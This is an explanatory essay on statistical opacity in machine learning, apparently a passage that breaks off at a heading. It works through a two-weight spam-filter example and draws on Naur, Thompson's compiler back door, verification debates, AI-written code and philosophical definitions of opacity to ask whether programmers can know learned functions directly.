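# Statistical opacity in machine learning and whether programmers can know their data and algorithms directly

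## What programmers write and what training produces

Machine learning is a way of building computer programs in which people supply examples and a procedure for fitting them, and a computer works out the detailed rules. Spam filters, speech recognition, machine translation and chatbots all depend on it. Since no person writes the detailed rules, it is not obvious how well the builders of such a system know what they have built. They may be able to know it directly, as a programmer can know an ordinary program by reading its code, or they may only be able to test it and draw inferences from the results. The second situation is called statistical opacity.

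Judging how far that predicament extends takes a little technical background, and a filter with two adjustable numbers can supply most of it.

### Three things called "the algorithm"

People who talk about "the algorithm" behind a chatbot or news feed may mean the training program, the training data or the learned function. It is useful to distinguish them because a claim can easily be true of the training program but false of the learned function.

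Programmers write the training program in an ordinary programming language. It contains instructions for reading examples, comparing the system's outputs with the desired ones and making corrections. The training data are the examples, such as e-mails that someone has marked as spam or not spam, photographs with captions, or a very large amount of text. Programmers choose the data but write little of it. Running the training program on the data produces the learned function, which maps inputs to outputs, for instance an e-mail to the probability that it is spam. Neither the training program nor the data contains this mapping explicitly.

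In machine learning, a model is a formula with adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Programmers fix the form of the formula beforehand, and training sets the weights. The form and the weights together carry out the learned function. The philosophers Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, point out that researchers often say "the model" when they mean only the learned function.

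In a book chapter called *Machine Learning*, the statistician Christoph Molnar describes machine learning as a "meta-algorithm", an algorithm that uses data to produce models that are algorithms too. Molnar is reluctant to say that the machine learns by itself, since people still have to program the learning part and the code that fits the finished model into a product. Petricek (2020), in *Is deep learning a new kind of programming*, observes that a trained model and an ordinary program hardly differ in execution, since in both cases a machine takes some input, carries out a long sequence of instructions and produces an output. They differ in construction, because somebody writes the logic of an ordinary program, whereas training adapts numerical parameters to sample data.

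### A spam filter with two weights

Sorting mail is an example of classification, the task of assigning an input to one of several categories. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, treat classification as central to language processing. Logistic regression is one of the simplest methods for it. Programmers write all four parts of such a classifier listed in the lecture slides *Logistic Regression*: a way of turning the input into numbers, a function that turns those numbers into a probability, a measure of error, and a procedure for reducing the error.

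Suppose the filter looks for only two words, "prize" and "meeting". It turns each message into two numbers: x₁ is 1 if the message contains "prize" and 0 if not, and x₂ does the same for "meeting". Each number has a weight, w₁ or w₂. The filter adds up z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and converts the sum into a probability of spam, p, with the sigmoid function:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid converts any number to one between 0 and 1. A sum of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a large positive sum gives one close to 1, and a large negative sum gives one close to 0. (This example leaves out the bias, a constant term that a real filter would also have.) Both weights start at 0, so before training every message gets a probability of 0.5 and the filter can't distinguish between messages.

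To improve it, the training program needs a measure of error, which goes by the name of loss: a number that is high when the prediction is far from the right answer and low when it is close. The usual loss for logistic regression, cross-entropy, equals −ln p for a message that is spam and −ln(1 − p) for one that is not. At p = 0.5 it comes to about 0.69 either way. The average loss over all the training examples is the empirical risk:

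R(w) = (1/n) Σ L(f(xᵢ; w), yᵢ)

Here n is the number of training examples, xᵢ is the input in example i, and yᵢ is its correct label, 1 for spam and 0 for anything else. The model's output on that input with weights w is f(xᵢ; w), L is the loss, and Σ sums over all n examples. The risk is "empirical" because it covers only the training examples. The programmers really care about the average loss on all future mail, which nobody can calculate.

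Gradient descent is the standard procedure for bringing the loss down. The gradient, ∇L, is a list of slopes, one for each weight, and each slope tells how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly while the others stayed put. Moving every weight against its slope therefore lowers the loss, as long as the step is small enough:

w ← w − η∇L

The arrow means "replace the old value with". The learning rate, η (eta), is a positive number that the programmers choose to scale the step. The program can take the gradient of the whole empirical risk, of the loss on one example, or of the average loss on a batch of examples.

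Suppose the learning rate is 0.5 and the training program processes one spam message that contains "prize" but not "meeting". The filter's probability, p, is 0.5, and the right answer, y, is 1. For this loss and this function, the slope for each weight is (p − y) times the input, so the slope for "prize" is (0.5 − 1) × 1 = −0.5. The new weight is 0 − 0.5 × (−0.5) = 0.25. The weight for "meeting" stays at 0 because its input was 0. If the same message arrives again, the filter gives it a probability of about 0.56, and the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.58.

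Programmers typed the formula, the starting values and the learning rate, and someone marked the message as spam. The program calculated 0.25 from these inputs, without anyone typing it. In a case this small, anyone can retrace the steps by hand.

Two more messages make the result less obvious. Suppose the next message is legitimate and contains "meeting". The same arithmetic lowers the weight for "meeting" to −0.25. The third message, a legitimate invitation to a meeting of a prize committee, contains both words. The sum is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0, so the probability is again 0.5 and both weights fall by 0.25, which returns "prize" to 0 and leaves "meeting" at −0.5. Training has worked, since the empirical risk over the three messages has fallen from 0.69 to 0.55. But someone who opened the finished filter and found a 0 next to "prize" could not tell from that number whether the word had ever appeared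 in spam. If the same code had processed the same three messages with the invitation first and the other two in their original order, the weights would have ended at about 0.03 for "prize" and −0.47 for "meeting".

### From one neuron to many

The spam filter is a neural network with a single neuron. A neuron is a small calculation that takes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the sum through a fixed function such as the sigmoid. Its output for a particular input is called its activation. The word "neuron" comes from biology, but the calculation only loosely resembles a brain cell.

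In a larger network the neurons form layers. The first layer takes the input, each later layer takes the activations of the layer before it, and the last layer produces the output. Programmers choose the architecture, which consists of the number of neurons, their arrangement and the fixed function they use. Stein and Raidl describe an architecture without particular weights as a class of possible functions, and training selects one of them. In the spam filter, a person decided that x₁ would stand for "prize", but nobody decided what the inputs to a neuron deep inside a network should stand for, because they come from other neurons.

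The update rule stays the same, with one slope for each weight. Each slope also depends on the current values of the other weights, which is one reason even specialists find the course of training hard to understand.

Starting every weight at 0 does not work in a network with layers, because neurons in the same layer that begin with identical weights receive identical corrections and remain copies of each other. Programmers avoid this with random initialisation. They choose a probability distribution rather than the starting weights themselves, and the program draws the weights from it. Two runs of the same code on the same data, with different draws, generally end with different weights.

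A low empirical risk does not prove much by itself, because a large enough network can nearly memorise its training examples. Programmers therefore keep some examples out of training, as a test set, and measure the finished function on those. If it does well, they accept it and usually put it to use. Otherwise they change the hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate and the architecture, as distinct from the weights, and train again. The test result is an estimate from a sample. If a filter sorts 980 out of 1,000 test messages correctly, its programmers can expect it to get about 98 per cent of similar mail right, give or take a percentage point, without knowing anything about how it does so.

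### The size of current language models

A language model is a network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next. Nobody needs to label the examples by hand, because the text already contains the right answer. The loss is again −ln p, where p is now the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next. To write text, a program picks a token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again.

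*K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026), the technical report on six language models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, gives unusually full figures for one such system. The largest model has 379 billion weights, of which it uses about 24 billion for any given token. Reading all the weights aloud at one per second would take about 12,000 years. Pre-training, the main phase of training, covered 15.1 trillion tokens in 450,000 updates of about 34 million tokens each. The learning rate peaked at 0.00014. The team used AdamW, a refinement of the rule above that smooths the gradient over recent steps and adjusts the step size for each weight. If every update changes practically every weight, pre-training made about 170 quadrillion small corrections of the kind that produced the 0.25.

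After pre-training, the team trained the model further on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully selected text. It then applied reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as searching for information, a checking program scores the outcome, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

The K2 Team released nearly everything, so each of the three senses of "the algorithm" corresponds to a separate set of files: 17 repositories of code, 21.6 terabytes of training data, and the final weights, which take up 758 gigabytes for the largest model. People wrote only part of the data. About 10 trillion tokens of the pre-training text are synthetic, produced by the team's own software pipelines.

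People typed in the hyperparameters, but they found many of them by experiment. To set the learning rate, the team trained small models at a range of values, saw that the best value fell roughly with the inverse square root of the number of weights in use, and extrapolated to the large model. The team also halved its planned batch size after trials on three small models, in which the smaller batch cut the final training loss by between 2.7 and 5.1 per cent. On text outside the training data, the gain was smaller, and the loss was slightly worse for one of the three models. This is a sensible way to choose hyperparameters, but it gives the engineers more evidence of a trend than an explanation of why the values work.

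Other developers have built much larger models than this. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) reports a model with 1.6 trillion weights trained on 33 trillion tokens, and *Kimi K3* (Moonshot AI, 2026) reports one with 2.8 trillion weights.

In *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), OpenAI writes, "We design the rules of training, but not the specific behaviors that emerge". Engineers at such a company can read every line of the training program, search the data and print any weight exactly. They can look up the learning rate they used, but they can't look up why the model gave a wrong answer to a particular question or what it will do with a question nobody has tried. It is unclear whether having all the files puts them in a better position to answer these questions than a careful outsider who runs tests. This raises the question of what programmers know about the learned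 function, and whether they know it by reading it or by estimating it from samples.

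## What a direct relation to a program would require

People who complain that nobody can read a learned function assume that people can read some other kind of program, usually one written by hand. Weizenbaum (1976), in *Science and the Compulsive Programmer*, called the programmer "a creator of universes for which he alone is the lawgiver", which would lead us to expect that programmers know the rules they write.

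A programmer has a direct relation to a system if she knows what it does and why from writing or reading it, without estimating anything from samples. The relation is mediated if her knowledge comes through an intermediary, such as a compiler, a test, a statistic or another model. Much ordinary software doesn't allow a direct relation, although it is supposed to be the clear case of one.

### Four conditions and a spam rule

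A fully direct relation would have to meet four conditions:

1. Somebody put each element of the program there for a reason.
2. One person can survey the whole program.
3. A reader can work out from the text what the program will do.
4. When somebody changes the text, a reader can trace the effect.

A program can meet some of these requirements and fail others. For example, a million-line program might have a good reason behind every line and still be far too long for one person to survey.

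Suppose a programmer writes this rule: if a message contains "prize" and the sender is not in the address book, move it to the spam folder; otherwise deliver it. She has a reason for both conditions, since strangers who announce prizes are usually swindlers, while a friend may really have won one. By contrast, nobody chose the 0 that the learned filter ended up with next to "prize". Her rule depends on only two facts about a message, so there are four kinds of message, and anyone can see that exactly one kind goes to the spam folder. If a colleague changes "and" to "or", a reader can tell, before anybody loses any mail, that the new rule will also remove every message from a stranger and every message from a friend that mentions a prize.

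Even with this rule, the programmer may need to look up how the programming language defines "contains" to know whether "PRIZE" in capitals counts. To estimate how much of next month's spam the rule will catch, she needs a sample of mail, just as the developers of a learned filter do. She can work out from the rule how it will treat any message she describes, but its success rate also depends on what people send.

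### Between the text and the machine

Before a computer can run source code, a compiler, which is itself a program, must translate it into machine instructions. *On "Sourcery," or Code as Fetish* (Chun, 2008) uses the example of adding two numbers, which takes five instructions in a notation one level above machine code: load the first number, load the second, add them, store the result and finish.

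Wendy Hui Kyong Chun, a media scholar, argues against Alexander Galloway, who holds that source code and its compiled version are logically equivalent, like one number written in base 16 and in base 2. Chun replies that compiling is a far bigger operation than converting a number. It multiplies the instructions and replaces symbolic names with real memory addresses, and the result still needs software libraries and carefully timed hardware. On this view, a text becomes the source of what a machine does only "after the fact", when everything else has worked. Chun calls source code a fetish because people credit the text with a power that belongs to a whole arrangement of machines and humans.

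Chun is right about the number of steps, but if every step preserves what the source specifies, a reader can safely ignore all five instructions and think about the sum. The more pressing worry is a compiler that does not preserve what the source specifies.

*Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) showed how to build a compiler with behaviour that doesn't appear in its source code. The C compiler is itself written in C, so an older version has to compile each new one. In Thompson's first, harmless example, a programmer wants the compiler to recognise "\v" as the symbol for a vertical tab. The programmer writes the tab's character code, 11, into the compiler's source and compiles it. The new compiler recognises "\v", so the programmer can replace the 11 in the source with "\v". The number no longer appears in the source, yet every later compiler built from it still produces an 11.

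Thompson then did the same with a back door. He added code that made the compiler recognise the Unix login program and mistranslate it, so that it accepted a password of his as well as the correct one. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have noticed this, so he added a second piece of code, which recognised the compiler's own source and inserted both pieces into the new compiler. After compiling once, he could delete both from the source. A reader could then check every line of the login program and the compiler and find nothing wrong, while each new compiler went on inserting the back door. Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

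*Ken Thompson* (2016), a blog post about the lecture, notes that compiler viruses spread through two sets of programming tools, Delphi in 2009 and Apple's Xcode in 2015. It also lists a countermeasure, diverse double-compiling. The tester compiles the suspect compiler's source with an unrelated compiler, uses the resulting compiler to compile the same source again, and compares the second result bit by bit with the suspect compiler. If compilation is repeatable, the two should match, so a difference is a warning. The test can miss a back door only if both compilers carry it.

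Someone who reads source code has a direct relation to the text and a mediated one to the running machine. The mediation is usually very reliable, and people can check it without estimating anything from samples.

Even when a compiler translates a program faithfully, the reader still has to work out what follows from the program's text. Chun quotes Alan Turing's remark that machines took him by surprise "with great frequency". Turing said it was a mistake to assume that a person who has a fact in mind sees all its consequences at once. That assumption is nearly true for the spam rule, but it soon becomes false as programs grow.

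### How much anyone can read

The spam rule has two yes-or-no conditions, which give four cases. Each additional independent condition doubles the number of cases. A program with 30 independent branches (points where it does one of two things, depending on a condition) therefore has 2³⁰, or 1,073,741,824, possible paths. A computer testing a million paths per second would test them all in about 18 minutes.

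The philosophers Symons and Alvarado assume in *Can we trust Big Data?* (2016) that programs average one branch for every ten lines. A 1,000-line program, very small by commercial standards, would then have 100 branches and, if they were all independent, 2¹⁰⁰ paths, or about 1.27 × 10³⁰. The same computer would need about 40 quadrillion years to test them, roughly three million times the age of the universe.

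Symons and Alvarado reject the remedy of dividing a program into modules and testing them separately. If 30 branches fall into three modules of ten, 3 × 1,024 = 3,072 tests are enough, provided nothing in one module affects the others. But modules interact, and the interactions create paths that no test of a single module covers. Large systems, such as climate models, also tend to grow piecemeal rather than from a modular plan.

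This is a strong argument against exhaustive testing, but a weaker one against reading. A billing program might offer 30 optional extras, with one line of code for each that adds a fixed charge if the customer ordered it. The program has over a billion paths, but anyone who reads the 30 lines knows what it will charge on every path, because the charges add up. A large number of paths prevents a reader from understanding a program only when the branches affect one another in ways that no short description covers. Real systems have plenty of branches like that, but the path count alone doesn't show how many.

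Symons and Alvarado also doubt that testers can rely on ordinary statistics, because testers cannot assume that errors are spread randomly among a program's paths. This is a fair warning about untested paths, but sampling is still useful for software. Testers who draw cases at random from those the program will handle in use can estimate how often it will fail on such cases, wherever the errors are. Developers often know the reliability of a large hand-written system this way, so estimating from samples did not begin with machine learning.

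Formal verification offers a way to cover every path through a program without running any of them. Somebody writes an exact specification of what the program should do and then proves that the program meets it. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) attacked the idea in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*. They argued that mathematicians come to trust a proof because other mathematicians read it, retell it and use it, whereas a verification is so long and dull that nobody will read it. They imagined a programmer who feeds 300 lines of code into an automatic verifier and gets back 20,000 lines and the word "VERIFIED". They also pointed out that people's requirements start out informal, so somebody has to turn them into a formal specification, and no formal proof can cover that step. The specification may itself be large and complicated, as with the payroll of the French national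 railway, which needed more than 3,000 pay rates.

The computer scientist Leslie Lamport, who answered De Millo and colleagues in a *Letter to the Editor*, thinks they made excellent observations but reached wrong conclusions, partly by choosing the most naive supporters of verification as their opponents. They thought it impossible to verify any system large enough for real work, but researchers have since produced machine-checked proofs for a C compiler, CompCert, and an operating-system kernel, seL4. Their point about informal requirements still holds. So does part of their point about reading, since a programmer who accepts a machine-checked proof of 20,000 lines has not surveyed it. She knows her program through another program, which is also a mediated relation, although it involves no sampling.

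One of their examples is Reverse Cuthill-McKee, an algorithm whose code is short enough to read. It rearranges large tables of numbers so that computers can process them more efficiently. Programmers knew from laboratory tests and daily use that it worked far better than the plain Cuthill-McKee algorithm, but it was years before anyone proved why. Until then, they could follow each step but knew only empirically that it was the better method.

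De Millo and colleagues also argue that altering one line, or even one bit, can wreck a system in ways nobody foresaw, while a substantial change may make no visible difference. This shows that programmers often can't predict the effect of a change, but tracing it afterwards is easier. They can run the old and new versions step by step on the same input and look for the point where the two diverge. In a big system the search may take weeks, but it usually ends at an instruction whose meaning the programming language defines.

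### Reasons that leave with the staff

Reading a program's code and documentation is a poor way to learn why it is designed as it is. *Programming as Theory Building* (Naur, 1985) describes a group, A, that had written a good compiler, and a group, B, that wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language. B had the full annotated program text, extensive written discussion of the design, and access to A for advice. In several major cases, B proposed patches that would have ruined the compiler's structure, although the documentation discussed at length the facilities that made those patches unnecessary. Members of A saw the problem instantly and suggested simple solutions within the existing design. Other programmers later took over B's compiler without help from A. After about ten years, the original structure was still visible, but haphazard additions had made it useless.

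Naur concluded that the main product of programming is a theory in the programmers' heads, with the text as a by-product. He took the word "theory" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. In Ryle's sense, a person who has a theory can do something and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. Programmers who have the theory of a program can explain which part of the world each piece of code deals with and why it is written that way. They can also see how a new demand resembles what the program already does, an ability that Naur thought nobody could reduce to rules. He said that a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up, even if computers still run it. He called it "strictly impossible" to revive the theory from documentation alone.

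Naur's evidence does not support so strong a claim. It consists of the compiler story and a 200,000-line system for monitoring factories. The people who diagnosed that system's faults relied almost entirely on the annotated code and what they had learned from years of working with it. Naur also concedes that a new team may, with great effort, arrive at some theory of a dead program, though it may differ from the original theory. His cases do make it plausible that a program's text records only some of the reasons behind it, and that the rest can be lost even if the text stays the same.

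Large organisations routinely use programs that nobody fully understands. Weizenbaum's *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (1972) describes huge military and government systems that teams of programmers built over many years. By the time such a system came into use, most of the original programmers had left or moved on to other work, and no person or small team could understand its inner workings. Decisions then followed rules that nobody knew explicitly. The rules also became very hard to change, because any substantial modification was likely to stop the system from working at all. Weizenbaum wrote that the Pentagon's systems had "in a very real sense no authors". His 1976 account of the programmer as a lawgiver seems to apply to smaller programs.

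Weizenbaum did not think all large programs were like this. A user who rejected an answer from Mathlab, a program for applied mathematics, was disagreeing with a specific mathematical theory, unless the program contained a mistake. The systems that worried him rested on no such theory. Programmers had patched them together from various techniques until they worked.

Weizenbaum's student Ronni Rosenberg made the complaint more precise in *Incomprehensible Computer Systems* (1980), which argues that whether a system is incomprehensible depends on who is using it and what they need to know, not on the system alone. A clerk may find an airline's reservation system clear while the analyst who has to modify it cannot follow it. Whether a program meets the four conditions depends on the same things. It may meet them for the programmer who wrote it last week but not for her successor, or for the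 same programmer in five years.

### When no person wrote the line

Tomas Petricek's essay *Is deep learning a new kind of programming* compares ordinary programs with trained networks by what people can do with each, without settling what understanding really is. This approach comes from the physicist Percy Bridgman, who held that a concept means no more than the operations people use in applying it, so that length measured by ruler and length measured by the travel time of light are different concepts. People construct programs, run them, and try to understand and verify them. To understand an ordinary program, people can study the code or ask whoever wrote it, but it is unclear what would count as understanding a deep network. With enough labour, they can also prove that an ordinary program matches its specification. For a network, they can prove that the code multiplies and adds the weights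 correctly, but it is hard to prove much about what the network does as a result.

Petricek admits that size makes the comparison less clear, since understanding a huge program already differs from understanding a small one. But he thinks one difference remains. Programmers write every line of an ordinary program and set every constant, so someone should know, or at least have once known, why a given part is there. Explaining a single weight in a deep network would require going back through the entire learning process.

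That was reasonable to write in October 2020. In June 2026 the AI company Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, a report by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark. According to State of AI's *No, 80% of Anthropic's Engineers Haven't Moved to Agents*, the company says in the report that its language model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code merged into its production codebase in May 2026. Before February 2025 the share was in the low single digits. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* mentions one engineer at the company who had not written a line of code in five months. Fortune (2026) reported that an OpenAI researcher who posts under the name Roon said in January 2026 that he no longer wrote any code.

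Such shares depend on what one counts. In an earlier dispute about Anthropic's figures, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* put the AI share at about 50 per cent for merged lines, but probably closer to 90 per cent for all useful code, including scripts that engineers run only once. By either measure, these companies now have a great deal of ordinary source code that no person wrote.

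Someone may still have understood the code when it was added. An engineer who reviews code carefully, and could defend each line, knows it about as well as a colleague who took it over from its author. But this may not happen often. Amplifying (2026) looked at 268 batches of changes by AI coding agents that were merged into significant public software projects, and found a human reviewer for 45.5 per cent of them. The sample is small, practice varied greatly between agents, and people can read code without registering as reviewers. But according to The Decoder, Anthropic's engineers were also shipping about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and their reading speed is unlikely to have risen as much.

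Engineers can ask Claude to explain a line of code it wrote, but the explanation is also the output of a learned function, so they have to check it against the code.

Petricek's reply therefore no longer holds for ordinary code in general. It was already weak for Naur's dead programs, since the people who once understood them might have retired or died, and for much of the new code there may never have been such a person. But a line of C means the same thing whether a person or a model wrote it, so people can still work out what it does, prove things about it and trace the effects of an edit. The size of a program limits how far they can do this, as it always has, and they will reach that limit sooner if there is eight times as much code.

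### Translating and estimating

Hand-written programs can become too large for anyone to follow, people can forget why they were written as they were, and they can depend on compilers that nobody has checked. The first two are old problems, and learned systems are largely an extreme case of them, but training a model differs from compiling a program.

A compiler is meant to preserve the meaning that a person, or now sometimes a model, specified in the source code. If the machine code does something else, that is a fault, because the source is the standard for judging it. Thompson's back door counts as an attack because the login program's source specified which passwords to accept. Training has no such standard for most of what it produces. The labels specify the right answers only for the training examples. For all other inputs, the training program estimates a function that nobody specified,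 usually one of many that would fit the examples about equally well.

The same code, data and random draws will give the same weights again on a machine that repeats its arithmetic exactly. The weights are then as fixed as a compiler's output, and one could argue that the training program specifies the learned function. But a programmer can't tell from the training program whether a filter has treated a new message correctly, because the program contains a procedure for adjusting numbers and no rule about such messages. That procedure may have run perfectly even if the filter got the message wrong. The two-word filter ended up with a different weight for "prize" when the invitation came first, and nothing in the code or the data makes either weight the correct one.

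## The statistical screen and other kinds of opacity

A programmer who has trained a model knows what she put into it and can measure what comes out. It is less clear whether she can know what happens in between except by measuring. The thesis of the statistical screen is that she cannot. The name is not standard, but many people who call neural networks black boxes seem to have something like this argument in mind:

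1. Programmers specify an objective (what training tries to achieve, usually a low loss), an architecture and data. They do not specify the learned function.
2. A statistical procedure selects that function from regularities across many examples.
3. The function's parts are therefore not there for reasons that any programmer had.
4. Programmers can know how the function behaves on new inputs only by measuring samples of its behaviour.
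5. So programmers have no direct relation to the learned function.

### Which steps hold up

Exact arithmetic makes training repeatable, so whoever supplies the objective, the architecture, the data and the random draws has picked out a single function. Someone could raise this as an objection to the first step, but people can pick a thing out without knowing much about it. For example, anyone who writes "the trillionth decimal digit of pi" has picked out exactly one digit, but few of them could name it.

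Programmers influence the function more than the first step suggests. By the no-free-lunch theorem, no classification method beats any other when averaged over all possible tasks. In *Computer simulations, machine learning and the Laplacean demon*, Boge and Grünke relay the practical lesson that programmers must build in preferences that suit the task. They often do this with a regulariser, an extra term in the loss. A common one penalises large weights, so training keeps a weight large only if doing so reduces errors enough to offset the penalty. Programmers shape the function by choosing this penalty, but it applies to all the weights at once and doesn't settle the value of any particular one.

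The second step describes most of what training does, but large networks can also memorise single examples, and the two-word spam filter's weights depended partly on the order of three messages. The word "statistical" can also mislead. *The paradoxical transparency of opaque machine learning* (Lo, 2022) compares a statistician and an engineer who fit the same formula to the prices of flats. The statistician wants to know how strongly location or the number of rooms goes with price, so each coefficient (the number that multiplies one such factor) matters in itself. The engineer wants good predictions and adds a regulariser. Location had a larger coefficient than the number of rooms before this change but may have a smaller one afterwards, and the engineer has no reason to mind if the predictions improve. So the weights in a learned function need not be good estimates of anything outside it,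 and an education in statistics does not teach anyone to read them.

On the third step, every weight arguably does have a reason, since it reached its value because changes in that direction lowered the loss. But this reason is the same for every weight, so it can't explain why one differs from another. People say in a similar sense that the heart is there to pump blood, although nobody designed it, and biologists had to study the heart to find out what it does. If researchers find out what part of a network does, that will also be a discovery, and the programmers will not have had it in mind when they started training.

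Ordinary code can lack principled reasons too, as in the patched-together systems that worried Weizenbaum. Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, calls such local fixes kludges, but somebody put each of them there on purpose. Genetic programming, another of Creel's examples, produces code that no programmer had a reason for. A computer runs a large pool of candidate programs on a task, keeps the most successful, swaps pieces between them, changes other pieces at random and repeats. The resulting code is often long and unintuitive, but people can still try to read it. The third step is therefore correct about learned functions, but it doesn't show that they are unreadable.

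The fourth step is false as it stands, because programmers can read weights exactly. The two-word filter finished with 0 for "prize" and −0.5 for "meeting", so it gives a probability of about 0.38 to any message that contains "meeting" and 0.5 to any other. We can work this out for every possible message from the weights alone, without testing the filter on any mail. Larger networks also consist of arithmetic. Creel points out that, at least for a smaller network, someone with the weights could trace each neuron's response to a new image and so predict how the network will classify it. A chatbot picks its tokens partly at random, but the probabilities it uses come from the same sort of calculation.

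However, each such calculation covers only one input. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10⁵⁰ possible ten-token prompts. A computer that ran a billion billion of them per second would need about 3 × 10²⁴ years to finish. To know anything general about those prompts without running them all, a programmer needs either a proof or a description of the function that is much shorter than the list of weights. If she has neither, she has to try some prompts and generalise.

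The fourth step is defensible in a narrower form. When a function has too many possible inputs to check, and nobody has a usable description of it or a proof about it, programmers can know its general behaviour on new inputs only from samples. This version depends on the state of research, and it would become false for a particular model if someone found a usable description of that model.

The conclusion depends heavily on this step, because a programmer can have a direct relation to a system by writing it or by reading it. The first three steps exclude writing, but only the fourth excludes reading. Sudmann's *On the Media-political Dimension of Artificial Intelligence* uses as a motto a 1976 remark by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, who denied that programs are black boxes because people designed them and "we can open them up and look inside". People did not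 design a learned function in the sense Newell and Simon meant, but they can open it up, and the dispute is about how much they learn by looking.

### What ten thousand clean tests establish

Suppose programmers test a model on 10,000 independent cases of the kind they expect in use, and it fails none of them. If its true failure rate were p, the probability of such a clean run would be (1 − p)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰. To find the largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, they set this probability to 5 per cent:

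(1 − p)^10,000 = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/10,000

If 10,000 tests produce no failures, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 in 10,000, because any higher rate would produce a clean run less than one time in twenty. For n clean tests the bound is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

The tests, then, are consistent with up to 300 failures in a million similar uses. There may be none, but 10,000 clean tests can't establish that. To lower the bound to one failure in a million, the programmers would need about three million clean tests. If one of the original 10,000 cases had failed, the bound would have risen to about 4.7 in 10,000.

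Even these figures assume that the tests are independent, that they resemble actual use, and that failures are judged correctly. Ten thousand rewordings of the same question are not independent tests. Users may turn to the model for things the testers never thought of, and someone who wants it to fail will search for weak points instead of choosing cases at random. Failures are also hard to judge in some tasks, such as giving legal advice, though they are easy to judge in spam filtering.

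The same bound applies to a hand-written billing program that has passed 10,000 tests. But its programmer can also read the 30 lines that add the charges and learn how the program handles bills that no test included. If the narrower fourth step is right, the developer of a large model has no such second source of evidence for general claims about the model's behaviour.

### Thick mediation and insight through opacity

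Similar ideas appear in the humanities. *Big Data, Thick Mediation, and Representational Opacity* (Alvarado and Humphreys, 2017) examines how big data became both a form of commerce and a form of knowledge. Alvarado and Humphreys use "datasphere" to mean the worldwide infrastructure of devices that collect, process and use data. A table in *The Datasphere*, a set of notes on the idea, lists speech, text and the telephone as thin mediation, in which one person reaches another, and the web as thick mediation, in which a machine stands between them. The telephone presumably counts as thin because it only carries what people say.

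Training would be an unusually thick case of mediation, since it produces a function that none of the people who supplied the examples wrote. But thick mediation is about how people relate to one another through computers, while the statistical screen is about how programmers relate to something they made themselves, and one could accept either idea without the other.

Dan McQuillan, a critic of data science, uses "insight through opacity" to describe how neural networks gain predictive power by forming features that no engineer defined and that people may be unable to translate into reasons. McQuillan worries mainly about what institutions do with the predictions. Lo retells one of his examples, in which an algorithm in Chicago produced a list of 420 people likely to be involved in a shooting, and a police commander visited them to warn them in person. People on such a list have a complaint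 whether or not the programmers understand the algorithm, because nobody has explained the decision to them.

### Opaque to whom

Much of the philosophical debate starts from a definition by Paul Humphreys, the co-author of the essay on thick mediation. He defines opacity relative to a person. A process is epistemically opaque to someone at a given time if she does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, meaning those that matter to what she is trying to know. It is essentially opaque to her if, given her nature, she cannot know them all.

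Boge and Grünke put these definitions into logical notation. In their version, a process is essentially opaque to a person if at every moment she lacks some relevant piece of information, though not necessarily the same piece each time. Someone who can look up any one of a trained network's 379 billion weights, but can never take them all in together, meets this condition if all the weights are relevant.

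Whether they are relevant depends on her purpose. Boge and Grünke count information as relevant if it helps justify accepting an output or gives insight into how the process gets from input to output. In *Deep opacity in AI*, Müller (2025) prefers Durán and Formanek's narrower definition, under which a process is opaque to a person who can't access and survey all the steps of its justification. An engineer who wants to know whether to trust a filter and a scientist who wants to know how it works could therefore both be right even if they disagree about whether it is opaque.

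Humphreys's definition also covers a lot of software that involves no learning. The code for simulating particle collisions at ATLAS, an experiment at the physics laboratory CERN, runs to about a million lines, and Boge and Grünke estimate that compiling it may produce a hundred million. No physicist will ever read all of it. Yet Boge and Grünke argue that physicists understand these simulations fairly well, because people wrote each part to represent some piece of physics and documented much of it, and they test the parts both separately and together. One portion of about 250,000 lines comes with some 70,000 lines of commentary. Training adds a different obstacle, which Boge and Grünke call opacity induced by the method. The program adjusts the weights without step-by-step human guidance, and the final weights do not record how it did so.

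Other writers sort opacity by its source. In 2016 Jenna Burrell distinguished deliberate secrecy, technical illiteracy, and a mismatch between mathematical optimisation in very many dimensions and the way people reason. The blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2016) calls these intentional, illiterate and intrinsic opacity. A company's programmers usually know its secrets and can read its code, so the first two forms mainly affect other people, but the mismatch affects programmers too. "Intrinsic" is a slightly unfortunate name, since the mismatch depends on the reader as well as the algorithm, and a reader with a different kind of mind might not have the problem.

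Müller's three kinds of opacity differ in who lacks knowledge and whether they could gain it. Shallow opacity affects the person subject to a decision, as when a bank rejects a credit-card application without giving its reasons, although it could find them out. In standard, or black-box, opacity, the bank's own analysts don't know the reasons either. In deep opacity, they cannot know them. Müller's main example of deep opacity is personal data. Nobody can know everything that a set of anonymous records might reveal, because someone may later invent a better method of analysis or combine the records with others.

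Programmers have no advantage over outsiders here, since neither can foresee such methods. Müller describes a partial remedy, differential privacy, which adds carefully measured noise to the answers a database gives. This limits what anyone can learn about an individual from those answers, even with methods that do not exist yet. Some guarantees are therefore possible despite this kind of deep opacity. It also mostly concerns data, and would exist even if every learned function were easy to read.

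### Whether insiders know more

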